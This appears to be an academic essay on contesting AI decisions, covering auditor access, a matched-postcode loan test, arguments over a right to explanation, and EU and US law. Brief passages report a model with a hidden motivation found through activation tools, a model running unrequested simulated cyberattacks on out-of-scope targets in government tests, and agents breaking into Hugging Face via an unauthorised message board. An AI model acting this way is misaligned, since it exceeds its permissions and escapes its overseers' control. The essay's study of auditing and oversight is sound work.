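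Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, treat contesting as an exchange between two parties. The challenged system needs a way to explain itself and correct faults, the challenger needs grounds for the challenge, and both need a way to interact. The challenger can be a person or another automated system. They say earlier work on contestability did not typically consider automated challengers. One program could then generate objections to another's decisions and submit them in a formal language. The paper proposes this approach but reports no working system of this kind. Whether such an exchange would count as accountability is a separate question.

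### Degrees of access

The most basic form of access is submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. Huang and Grote accept a cap on queries because someone with enough outputs may be able to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. But a cap can leave discrimination undiscovered. For example, a woman who is not white might still be denied an interview if she changed only her race or only her sex in the application, but get one if she changed both. Testing every combination of changes to three such yes-or-no features takes seven queries, and testing ten features takes 1,023. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help people choose which queries to make.

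Logs record what the system did in real cases. They can include the input, the output, the model version and, for a language model that acts on a computer, the steps it took. The applicant needs the log to discover that the bank recorded the wrong savings figure. A regulator needs logs because a bank that recognised her test files could answer them with a fairer model than the one it uses on customers. She can resubmit logged applications and check whether the answers match the original decisions.

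A reviewer who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can run her own copy and test it without the developer watching. She can also inspect the activations that each input produces, which matters most when the outputs reveal little. Auditors of the altered Haiku model almost never identified its hidden motivation without a tool that turns activations into text.

Training data can help explain where a pattern came from. If a loan model penalises a postcode, the data may show that people there defaulted more often, or that loan officers used to turn them away. For a language model, a reviewer could search for the training documents that led to an unwanted behaviour.

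The highest level of access lets an auditor intervene inside the system by switching off a component, changing an activation or retraining the model. An auditor may observe that an activation accompanies a behaviour, and can then change the activation to test whether it helps produce that behaviour. Leofante and colleagues describe a method called FIND, which uses word clouds to show people which words certain units in a text classifier respond to. People can then correct the classifier by disabling units that respond to the wrong words and retraining it to work without them.

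These forms of access need not come in this order, and an applicant may well see her own file but not be able to query the model. She also needs a standard for judging whether the decision was correct, such as the bank's lending threshold or a rule against using certain information, and somebody who can overturn the decision. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users who had dealt with content moderation. Some platforms had no review process. Many of the 230 users who appealed had trouble doing so, often because the platform gave no instructions, and some complained that they got no response.

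### A thousand pairs of applications

A regulator who can only submit queries can still establish a good deal. Suppose she takes 1,000 applications and submits each one twice, with a postcode from district A and then with one from district B. She changes nothing else. In 90 pairs the model refuses only the A version, and in 10 it refuses only the B version. Let r be the number of pairs in which it refuses both:

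| | Refuses B version | Approves B version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses A version | r | 90 |
| Approves A version | 10 | 900 − r |

The model refuses r + 90 applications from A and r + 10 from B. The difference is 80 in 1,000, or 8 percentage points, whatever r is. If r is 200, for example, the refusal rates are 29 and 21 percent.

Since the two files in each pair are otherwise identical, only postcode can account for the different answers. It affects the model's decisions by a net 8 points in these applications. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, a single mismatched pair would have proved that postcode matters. If its answers vary at random, chance could produce some mismatches, but these should fall about equally on both sides. The probability that chance alone would put at least 90 out of 100 on A's side is less than one in a quadrillion. If the 1,000 files are a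 random sample of the bank's applications, the net effect across all its applications is probably between about 6 and 10 points.

The regulator can also use the ten reversed pairs to learn something about how the model works, without any readable account of it. If the model were a scorecard that gave each postcode a fixed number of points, changing the postcode from A to B could shift decisions in only one direction. So unless the model's answers are partly random, the effect of postcode must depend on what else is in the file.

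She has not learned why the model treats the districts differently. It may have picked up a real difference in repayment, copied past prejudice, or used postcode as a stand-in for race. Huang and Grote note that the last is possible where neighbourhoods are segregated. She also has not shown that the difference in treatment is unjustified. If people in A repay less often, the decisions may be correct by the bank's standard, but they might still break a rule against using postcode. Repayment records would help explain why the treatment differs, but deciding whether it is justified requires a judgment about what lenders may take into account.

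The overall figure also doesn't show whether a particular applicant has a complaint. An applicant from A has one on this ground if changing her postcode would turn her refusal into an approval, but not if the model would refuse her under either postcode. On Huang and Grote's account, she may make this complaint even if the bank can point to a smaller change, such as a slightly higher income, that would also have secured the loan. A test with no mismatches would not clear the bank, because another entry, such as the branch where she applied, could carry much the same information as her postcode.

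### Contesting without understanding

One objection is that people cannot contest what they do not understand. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions and discussed a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm. One expert said that people cannot contest a system unless they know what it is, what it is for and how it works. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) include a similar condition in their formal definition of contestability, which requires every decision to come with an explanation that humans can interpret. They argue that contestation becomes arbitrary without explainability.

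But the regulator's challenge is not arbitrary, because she has measured an effect and the bank can repeat her test. Moreira and colleagues themselves allow for partial contestation based on outcomes or patterns when full explanations are unavailable. Their formula for whether a challenge succeeds has terms for the challenge, the decision and the system, but none for the explanation.

Leofante and colleagues say that an applicant does not strictly need an explanation to contest an output, since she may object to the refusal whatever the reason for it. They do consider explanations essential for contesting how the model reached that output, or the model as a whole. In their example, a model approves only people in continuous employment, so a career break disqualifies an applicant. An applicant who learns only that career breaks counted against her can object to the model using them. If she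 sees the rule, she can argue that parental leave should not count as an interruption.

The example is persuasive about reasoning, but a reviewer can use the postcode test to challenge a whole model without an account of its reasoning. If the test result itself counted as an explanation, then so would any evidence about a system's behaviour, and the objection would no longer require anyone to understand how the system works internally.

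Reviewers still need some understanding of a system to decide what to test. The regulator suspected postcode and could change that column in the file. An auditor looking for a hidden objective in a language model has no list of columns to try, and could submit thousands of questions that have nothing to do with that objective. Even an unreliable explanation may help the auditor decide where to look, provided the auditor tests what it suggests rather than accepting it as a finding.

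Understanding matters again when the bank defends the test result. The experts in Schmude and colleagues' study distinguished descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative explanations, which give the reasons for its decisions and for using it at all. To show that the 8-point difference is acceptable, the bank would have to give reasons for using postcode that the regulator can assess. Describing the model's calculations would not be enough, and the bank could give its reasons without making every calculation readable. Some of the experts came through the researchers' own networks, so the study is better evidence of how specialists distinguish explanations than of what people manage in actual disputes.

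### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators of the most capable language models depend heavily on what developers agree to provide, which is sometimes more than customers get. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's model before release and with its filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task. Someone testing the public version, with the filters on, could easily have missed this.

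Other findings require records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Querying the same model again could not have recovered those exchanges.

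Developers can also withdraw access. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations. Such a pause may be a sensible precaution, but the developer under review decides when it begins and ends.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could have steadier access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Anthropic committed to them on its own. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Both commitments are voluntary. Embedded evaluators could get logs, activations and the chance to intervene before a release, but they would also need the freedom to choose their own tests and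 to take the results to someone who can stop the release.

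## Whether people are owed reasons they can understand

A regulator can show that a model penalises applicants from a certain postcode even if nobody understands how the model works. But an applicant refused by a bank may still feel that it owes her reasons she can understand, whatever tests other people run on her behalf. Some philosophers think that treating people fairly includes giving them such reasons. Others think that reasons matter only as a means to good decisions, and that a reliable system can do without them.

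Both sides speak of "explanation", which can mean either a causal account of a decision or a justification of it, roughly the distinction that the experts in Schmude and colleagues' study drew. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) illustrates the difference with a government tax on sugary drinks. Lower child obesity justifies the tax, but the causal explanation is that the legislators who passed it owned shares in bottled-water companies. For a loan refusal, a causal account would trace how the model got from the applicant's file to its answer. A justification would cite the bank's lending rule, give the reasons for having it, and show that it covers the applicant's case.

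### Speaking up for oneself

In Kafka's *The Trial*, the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know or answer a charge he hasn't heard. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) says he lacks *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to navigate an institution's rules. This ability includes having a say in the rules, planning around them and getting mistakes corrected. Teachers in Washington, D.C., had a milder version of this problem after the city began evaluating them with a complex model in 2009. Those who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

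Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they cannot avoid an institution with power over their prospects, such as a welfare office or the credit system.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

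If all four are true, such institutions owe explanations to the people whose cases they decide. The affected person must be able to understand the explanation, which is mainly a justification that gives the rules applied to her and the chief reasons for them. Vredenburgh also includes causal information about the world that helps people plan, such as what generally enables them to repay loans. The right does not extend to the causal history of the decision in her case.

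One objection to the third premise is that evidence of wrongdoing may be enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on the employers' personality test. Nobody explained the rejections to him, but his father filed a discrimination complaint based on this one piece of evidence. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have known they had anything to complain about. Someone who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score still needs the employer's reasoning to see what is wrong with it. She is unlikely to know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful.

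This reply shows that applicants need help to use evidence, but the help could come from an adviser instead of an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases a right to an explanation is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, since people who get no explanation may never discover that they had grounds for a challenge, and Behm himself needed a friend's remark to discover his.

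The premise about cost faces a dilemma. A simple explanation may omit what matters, a detailed one may be useful only to experts, and tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring a general description of the rules and free expert help in using it. An Australian system for detecting overpaid benefits shows how useful a general description can be. The system assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims a benefit reserved for people earning under $800 a fortnight. The system would credit her with $1,000 in every fortnight and treat all her benefit as overpaid. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people in her position could challenge their debts without learning how the system had processed their own files.

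That method can be stated in a sentence, whereas a neural network may have no rule that anyone can state so briefly. Vredenburgh suggests describing complex models through simpler ones that approximate them, but this lets a provider choose a convenient account, as Bordt and colleagues found post-hoc explanations do. Vredenburgh would go further when the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, and would bar it from using an opaque procedure that gives them no opportunity to learn how to comply. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

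### Power exercised in the public's name

In March 2025, the US State Department announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke", under which an AI tool would search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. The press reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government gave the students no evidence and did not explain how it was using the tool. For Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, the students were not the only people with a grievance, because the public could not judge what the government was doing. The argument runs as follows:

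1. Officials who use an algorithm to distribute benefits and burdens exercise power on behalf of the public.
2. In a democracy, citizens must be able to judge this use of power and hold officials to account for it.
3. They can do so only if officials justify it in terms that citizens understand.
4. Officials therefore owe the public an intelligible justification of the algorithms they use.

On this argument, the system must be justified to the public as a whole. The justification must cover what the system is meant to achieve, how well its training serves that purpose, and how it affects different groups in society. Citizens need not accept the justification, which may be openly partisan, but they must be able to understand and dispute it. Causal facts about the model can support the justification but not replace it. For example, if a child-protection algorithm classifies a family as high-risk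 partly because of the parents' shopping habits, telling the parents so does not show that the classification is appropriate.

One objection is that citizens already rely on experts to assess medicines and bridges. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. Pamuk replies that whoever explains a technical system to the public gains power over both officials and citizens. Government agencies often do not understand the systems they use, so they hire outside experts, frequently from the company that built the system. These experts choose what to simplify and what to leave out, and their interests may differ from the public's.

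Pamuk's reply is strongest for choices about values. Citizens can debate how many needless investigations of families are acceptable to find one more child in danger without understanding a neural network. But they still need experts to tell them whether the system makes the trade-off that officials claim. An official could give an excellent public defence of a policy that the algorithm does not carry out, and only testing would reveal this.

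A justification addressed to the public may also be of little use to an individual. A mother could agree with every aim of the child-protection system and still have no idea why it singled out her family. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that giving somebody adequate reasons is part of respecting her as an agent, and that an agency falls short of that respect when it bases its decision on a prediction nobody can explain, even if the prediction is correct. By their argument, the agency owes the mother a justification of its decision. Their argument also shows that the moral case for reasons does not depend entirely on catching mistakes.

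### Whether explanations improve decisions

People who care only about results may be unmoved by appeals to respect or democracy. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, tries to persuade them on their own terms:

1. We should judge a way of making decisions by the quality of the final decisions.
2. In high-risk settings, the final decision usually belongs to a person whom the AI system advises.
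3. Without explanations, people often follow bad advice or reject good advice, and they find it harder to correct mistakes afterwards.
4. Good explanations would reduce both problems.
5. So even people who care only about outcomes have a reason to want explanations.

In this argument, explanations are mainly for the person using the system, such as a doctor or recruiter. They are also for developers and affected people, who help correct mistakes. Of the three arguments, this one comes closest to requiring a causal account, because the user has to judge whether the system reached its output for good reasons.

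Buijsman has considerable evidence for the third premise. In one experiment, people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. The AI system was right 86 percent of the time, but people were right only 53.9 percent of the time with its advice and 55.5 percent without it. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. A study of 181 professional recruiters found the opposite mistake. They put in less effort with a system that was 85 percent accurate than with one that was 75 percent accurate, and they did worse. Another experiment gave management consultants GPT-4 for a business problem on which it lacked important context, and their answers were 23 percent worse than those of consultants working without it.

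The fourth premise is weaker. Several studies found that showing people the importance of each feature, or a counterfactual, did little or nothing to improve their decisions. Buijsman replies that the participants also became no better at predicting the system's outputs, so these methods had not given them any understanding. In a few other studies, explanations designed for the task reduced overreliance. In another, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who saw only the answers relied on it more, and kept doing so after its answers got worse.

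The reply is reasonable, but it makes the premise hard to test, because one can blame any disappointing result on a poor explanation. We also learn little from these experiments about adversarial review, where the other side may design an explanation to win undeserved trust for the system.

A more direct objection is that the hotel experiment seems to favour removing the human. If the system alone is right 86 percent of the time and people using it are right about 54 percent of the time, someone who cares only about outcomes should let the system decide. Buijsman concedes that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system that produces better final results. He doubts that this will happen often when people must choose whether to follow the system's advice, and he proposes giving AI a different role, in which a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system.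 He therefore ends up requiring a justification of the decision, although his premises concern explanations of the system.

### Reliability instead of reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. The bioethicist Alex John London uses these examples to argue that medicine already relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses his argument at length. London points out that plausible theories have sometimes led doctors to choose treatments that harmed patients, and that clinical trials are a better guide. He would judge diagnostic algorithms the same way. Insisting on an explainable but less accurate algorithm could leave patients with undiagnosed diseases or expose them to unnecessary tests.

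Buijsman objects that a treatment is not a decision. A doctor who cannot explain how aspirin works can still explain why she prescribes it, such as that it helped similar patients in trials. London has a good reply, which is that a doctor could equally say she follows an algorithm because it did better than doctors in trials. This reason justifies her decision without explaining how the algorithm works, and most patients could understand it.

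Durán and Jongsma turn this idea into a general theory of trust. On their view, a doctor is justified in believing that an AI system's recommended dose of chemotherapy is right if the system's process reliably gives trustworthy results. Reliability requires more than a high test score. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs might pass an accuracy test, but it would not be reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality. Only the experts who build, test and maintain the system need to understand the evidence about its performance and construction, and nobody needs to follow how it reached a particular output.

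They also argue that explanation tools cannot solve the problem, because people would need a reason to believe the tool's account of the system, then a reason to believe that reason, and so on. Buijsman replies that this regress can stop. For example, a counterfactual correctly identifies a change that would alter the output, and anyone who can rerun the system can confirm it. He admits that such tools fall well short of making the system transparent.

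Cappelen and Dever raise a deeper difficulty with relying on a track record. Suppose a network has learned to recognise photographs of stop signs. All we know from its training is that it responds to some property that most of the stop-sign pictures had and most of the others lacked. That property may be too complicated for any human to grasp, and a stop sign may no longer have it once somebody sticks a few bits of coloured tape on the sign. Cappelen and Dever do not consider this objection conclusive, and defenders of reliability can respond by testing the system on more varied and deliberately difficult cases. In adversarial review, someone other than the developer should choose those cases.

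A model's overall reliability also doesn't show that it was right about a particular applicant. If a bank's model is right about 95 applicants in 100, the bank has a good reason to use it, but an applicant who disputes her refusal claims to be one of the other five. Buijsman compares the argument from reliability to John Rawls's account of criminal trials, in which a procedure can be just if it reaches the right result often enough. But trials are reliable partly because defendants can present evidence and appeal to higher courts. The analogy therefore supports giving the applicant a way to contest her refusal, even if the model has an excellent record.

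### The standard we apply to people

Robbins, whom Buijsman also discusses, thinks that decisions should have to be explained when they seriously affect others, whoever or whatever makes them. A person has to explain why he hit someone, but not why he wants Chinese food for dinner. By the same reasoning, a program that plays the board game Go doesn't have to explain its moves. This narrows the readability requirement but doesn't refute it, because the loan refusal and the hidden objective in a language model both matter to other people.

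For high-stakes decisions, Robbins adds that a reviewer can use an explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. But in that case, he argues, programmers could write those considerations into explicit rules and would not need machine learning. Buijsman convincingly replies that people can tell whether someone is driving well, and for the right reasons, without being able to write down rules for driving. Similarly, a loan officer who could not write a formula that predicts repayment can still see that an applicant's taste in films is a bad reason to refuse her. He has to understand the justification of the decision.

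Zerilli and colleagues object that people often hold machines to a higher standard than they hold one another. People accept that a judge has given reasons for a verdict even though she cannot report what her neurons were doing when she reached it. Cappelen and Dever agree that humans have always justified their actions without knowing how the networks in their heads are structured. They conclude that explaining an AI system's decisions does not require a causal account of its internal calculations, and they are tempted to call such an account irrelevant.

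The comparison with people weakens the case for requiring a causal account, but not the case for requiring a justification, because we do expect judges and officials to give reasons. Cappelen and Dever imagine an applicant called Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. They say she is entitled to a justification for the refusal that she herself can understand, and that telling her the algorithm is reliable isn't enough. They admit that their theory of what an AI system's outputs mean does not yet provide a way to obtain such a justification.

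There are also good reasons to treat machines differently in some ways. A reviewer can cross-examine an official, compare her answers with her past conduct, and punish her for lying. These checks work less well on a language model whose stated reasons may have little to do with its next decision. But a reviewer can rerun a model thousands of times, which is impossible with a judge. It is reasonable to use the checks available in each case. Evidence about inner workings can matter for people too. If a judge's verdicts changed abruptly after a head injury, a brain scan might be important evidence, even if she justified each verdict well.

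### A correct diagnosis nobody can explain

Suppose an AI system correctly diagnoses a patient with a serious disease from a scan, although no doctor can see anything wrong and nobody knows what the system detected. London's argument seems strongest here, since ignoring the diagnosis would harm the patient. The patient and her doctor also want the same thing, so she has little reason to suspect that anyone is misleading her.

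A patient diagnosed with the help of an AI system still has to decide whether to accept treatment. Chan, as summarised by Buijsman, holds that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. London could reply that the doctor can explain the recommendation by citing the system's record. But that record needs careful explanation. Suppose a disease affects 100 people in 10,000. The system detects 95 of them and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, or 5 percent. It is right about 95 percent of everyone it examines, but only 95 of the 590 people it flags are ill, or about 16 percent. A patient told only that the system is "95 percent accurate" might agree to a dangerous treatment that she would refuse if she knew the 16 percent figure.

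At 16 percent, the sensible next step is another test. Buijsman describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which one radiologist and one AI system examined each patient's images independently. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient was referred for more tests. This arrangement detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved work. The system's unexplained output was in effect a reason to look more closely, and the eventual diagnosis did not depend on it.

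If no further test exists, the argument for reliability is much stronger. A patient could reasonably accept treatment because the system is usually right about people like her, provided her doctor explains the chance of error and what the treatment involves. She would then have a reason she can understand for acting on a diagnosis that nobody can explain. Requiring a causal explanation as well would deny her a treatment she may reasonably want.

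### A benefit refusal only an expert can refute

Suppose a welfare office refuses a disability benefit because of a model's assessment. An independent adviser tests the model and finds that it misreads a combination of medical codes. The claimant cannot follow the adviser's statistical evidence, but the tribunal's own expert checks it and the tribunal awards her the benefit.

This result is consistent with the contestability view. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency*, suggests that being able to challenge a system's outputs may be an acceptable alternative when its inner workings cannot be made transparent. The implications of the argument from self-advocacy are less obvious, since an expert did much of the advocacy. Vredenburgh's own proposal would allow such help. People have other things to do, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to master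 every institution that affects them. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. A helpful expert would have been more useful to them than a longer notice.

The claimant does need to understand some things for herself. She has to know that the office refused her on medical grounds and that she can appeal, or she may never contact the adviser. She should also be able to tell the tribunal how her condition affects her. Meyerson and Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, argue that people are entitled to a hearing even when it isn't needed to reach the right result. After the appeal, somebody should tell her in plain words that the model misread her medical record. These demands concern the decision and the outcome of her challenge, so she can understand what she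 needs to without reading the adviser's proof.

Pamuk's worry about experts becomes serious if the adviser works for the welfare office or for the company that sold it the model. The claimant then cannot check the proof and has no good reason to trust the person who did. A second expert working for her would help, as would a tribunal with its own expert. If her country offers neither, she can hardly use her right to appeal.

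Another option is to prevent such refusals. Buijsman cites Zerilli and colleagues' description of a health insurance company where an AI system automatically pays claims that it scores highly enough, and an employee examines the others without its help. Every refusal therefore comes from a person who can give reasons for it. But employees who know how the process works may be more suspicious of the claims that reach them, and Buijsman reports only that many of these claims eventually succeed. The arrangement also assumes that the employees' stated reasons are their real ones.

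### An intelligible reason that was not the real one

Suppose, finally, that a welfare office tells a claimant it has refused her because she missed an interview. She understands this, but the model's output depended on her postcode, and the office would have refused her whether or not she attended. If she did attend, she can prove it and appeal. If the office had told her nothing, she might have looked for the real reason, so a false explanation can leave her worse off than none. She could also attend every interview next year and be refused again. Like Bordt and colleagues, Vredenburgh holds that explanations must be true to be useful.

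The case is harder if she did miss the interview and the rules allow a refusal for that reason. The office has then given her a sound justification that played no part in its decision. Vredenburgh argues that accountability does not usually require knowing the decision-maker's actual motives, since the general rules are often enough to expose a mistake. Someone who cares only about outcomes may also see nothing to correct, because the refusal was permissible.

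But suppose the office excuses people from other districts who miss interviews. The claimant then has a strong complaint about unequal treatment, but she could not discover it from even the clearest letter about her own case. Vredenburgh recommends looking for statistical patterns and requiring decision-makers to justify themselves when a troubling one appears. The test with matched postcodes would provide causal evidence of this kind, and the claimant would only need to know the result.

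The sugary-drinks tax raises the same issue among humans. The tax may be an excellent policy whatever the legislators' motives, so a citizen deciding only whether to support it can ignore the legislators' shares in bottled water, but should want to know about them when deciding whether to trust the same legislators with the next tax. Similarly, a sound justification may be enough to let one refusal stand, but a reviewer deciding whether the office can keep using its model needs evidence of what actually causes the refusals.

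## What European and American law require

Courts and legislators have made some of these moral claims legally enforceable, and the duty depends on who is examining the system. In the European Union, a person refused credit can demand an explanation she understands, and a regulator can demand access to a model. In the United States, a committee of judges and lawyers has spent more than three years considering what a court should know about an AI system before a jury hears its conclusions.

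### A phone contract in Vienna

The leading European judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. When a fully automated decision significantly affects someone, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency owed CK this information even though it was the operator that had refused the contract, because the Court had already held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it.

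The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good. This explanation was easy to read, but it could hardly account for the refusal, and a court in Vienna saw clear signs that it was false.

Another Austrian court had already ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The agency gave CK nothing more, and the city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so she sued again. The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could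 check all this.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The agency could not meet this duty by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It also could not use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse for not explaining it. At a minimum, CK had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used.

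The Court also suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be adequate. The Vienna court could decide that it was enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

Huang and Grote observed that a counterfactual would reveal a mistake in someone's file only by chance, and the Court did not say which changes a company must report. But Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their data, so they can look for mistakes without any explanation of the model. The Court treated the right to check one's data as separate from the right to an explanation.

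### How far the judgment supports readability

The Court held that the affected person herself must be able to understand the explanation, which is the strictest version of the readability requirement in terms of who the reader must be. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision. The Court reasoned that these rights would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons for the decision.

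A regulator can mount a challenge without this understanding by submitting pairs of applications with different postcodes. CK could not have done so because she could not query the agency's model. The judgment is therefore good authority for what a company owes an individual, but it doesn't establish that a reviewer with better access needs the same thing.

The Court also required the explanation to be faithful, since it had to describe the procedure "actually applied". The Vienna court had pointed out that the right would be useless if a company could give false information that nobody could check. The Court of Justice dealt with only part of this worry. CK was entitled to see the credit profile that the agency had sent to the operator, and if it differed from what the agency had told her, the agency had to explain the difference. Comparing the two accounts would let her catch an inconsistency,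 but not a false account that the agency had given to both her and the operator.

The same difficulty arises when a complex model has no single true explanation. Bordt and colleagues would doubt that an agency using such a model could state the principles it had applied to one person without choosing among several explanations. The Court did not specifically address post-hoc explanations. To be safe, an agency could use a simpler model whose principles it can state.

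The agency had also claimed that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access in such cases, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion. A company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might then receive a partial explanation while a judge reads the rest.

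This procedure creates a second reviewer with more access than the first. The Vienna court had asked whether that reviewer should also check that the company's account was accurate, but the Court of Justice spoke only of balancing interests. Data protection authorities have the power to obtain any information they need for their work, so an authority could check the account if it had the staff and the will.

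### The explanation right in the AI Act

The GDPR provisions apply when a machine decides alone, so many banks could avoid them by having an employee approve each refusal. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers such cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand that the organisation clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides this right.

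A bank employee could satisfy much of Article 86 without knowing how the model works. He might write that the model rated the applicant as a high risk, that he gave its rating more weight than her long employment, and that the bank does not lend to people in that category. The applicant would learn who made the decision and how the model was used, and she might object that the employee had deferred to it. She would not learn why the model rated her as it did, unless a court held that the reason was one of the decision's main elements. Article 86 therefore supports a readable justification of the decision more clearly than a readable account of what caused the rating.

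It is unclear whether people can use the right yet. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so its date may not have moved. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that the right has no effect until the rules defining those systems apply. In the meantime, an applicant refused by a fully automated system can rely on the GDPR.

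### What the Commission can demand from developers

The AI Act has different rules for the makers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can begin by requesting a developer's documentation and any further information it needs. Under Article 92, its AI Office can also evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

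To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to it through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it queries, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

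Article 92 mentions source code, but a language model's source code contains little of what the model learned. What it learned is in the weights, which the article does not mention, and in the activations they produce. Queries and source code alone would probably not have revealed the altered Haiku model's hidden motivation. "Further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include weights and activations, and the article's purpose supports that reading, but a developer worried about theft of its weights has a strong reason to dispute it.

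Article 92 fits the contestability view well. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure so that the developer can respond. The finding must therefore be readable, even if the evidence behind it is a pattern of numbers that only a program can interpret. The Commission's experts may use any suitable test, and it does not need a readable explanation of the model before acting against it. The main advance over the voluntary arrangements between developers and outside evaluators is that a developer can no longer end the review by withdrawing access. But an individual in CK's position cannot order an evaluation and benefits from these powers only if the Commission chooses to use them.

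### Reliability in American courts

American rules require lenders to tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them. The recent American debate is about courts, which increasingly have to decide whether to admit AI output as evidence.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in federal courts, lets an expert testify only if the party calling her shows that her testimony is probably reliable. If she relied on an AI system, the judge must also consider whether the system is reliable. A witness who is not an expert can avoid this test. For example, a technician who has no idea how a face-recognition program works might run it and tell the jury that it matched the defendant. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces a summary in which the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from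 testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

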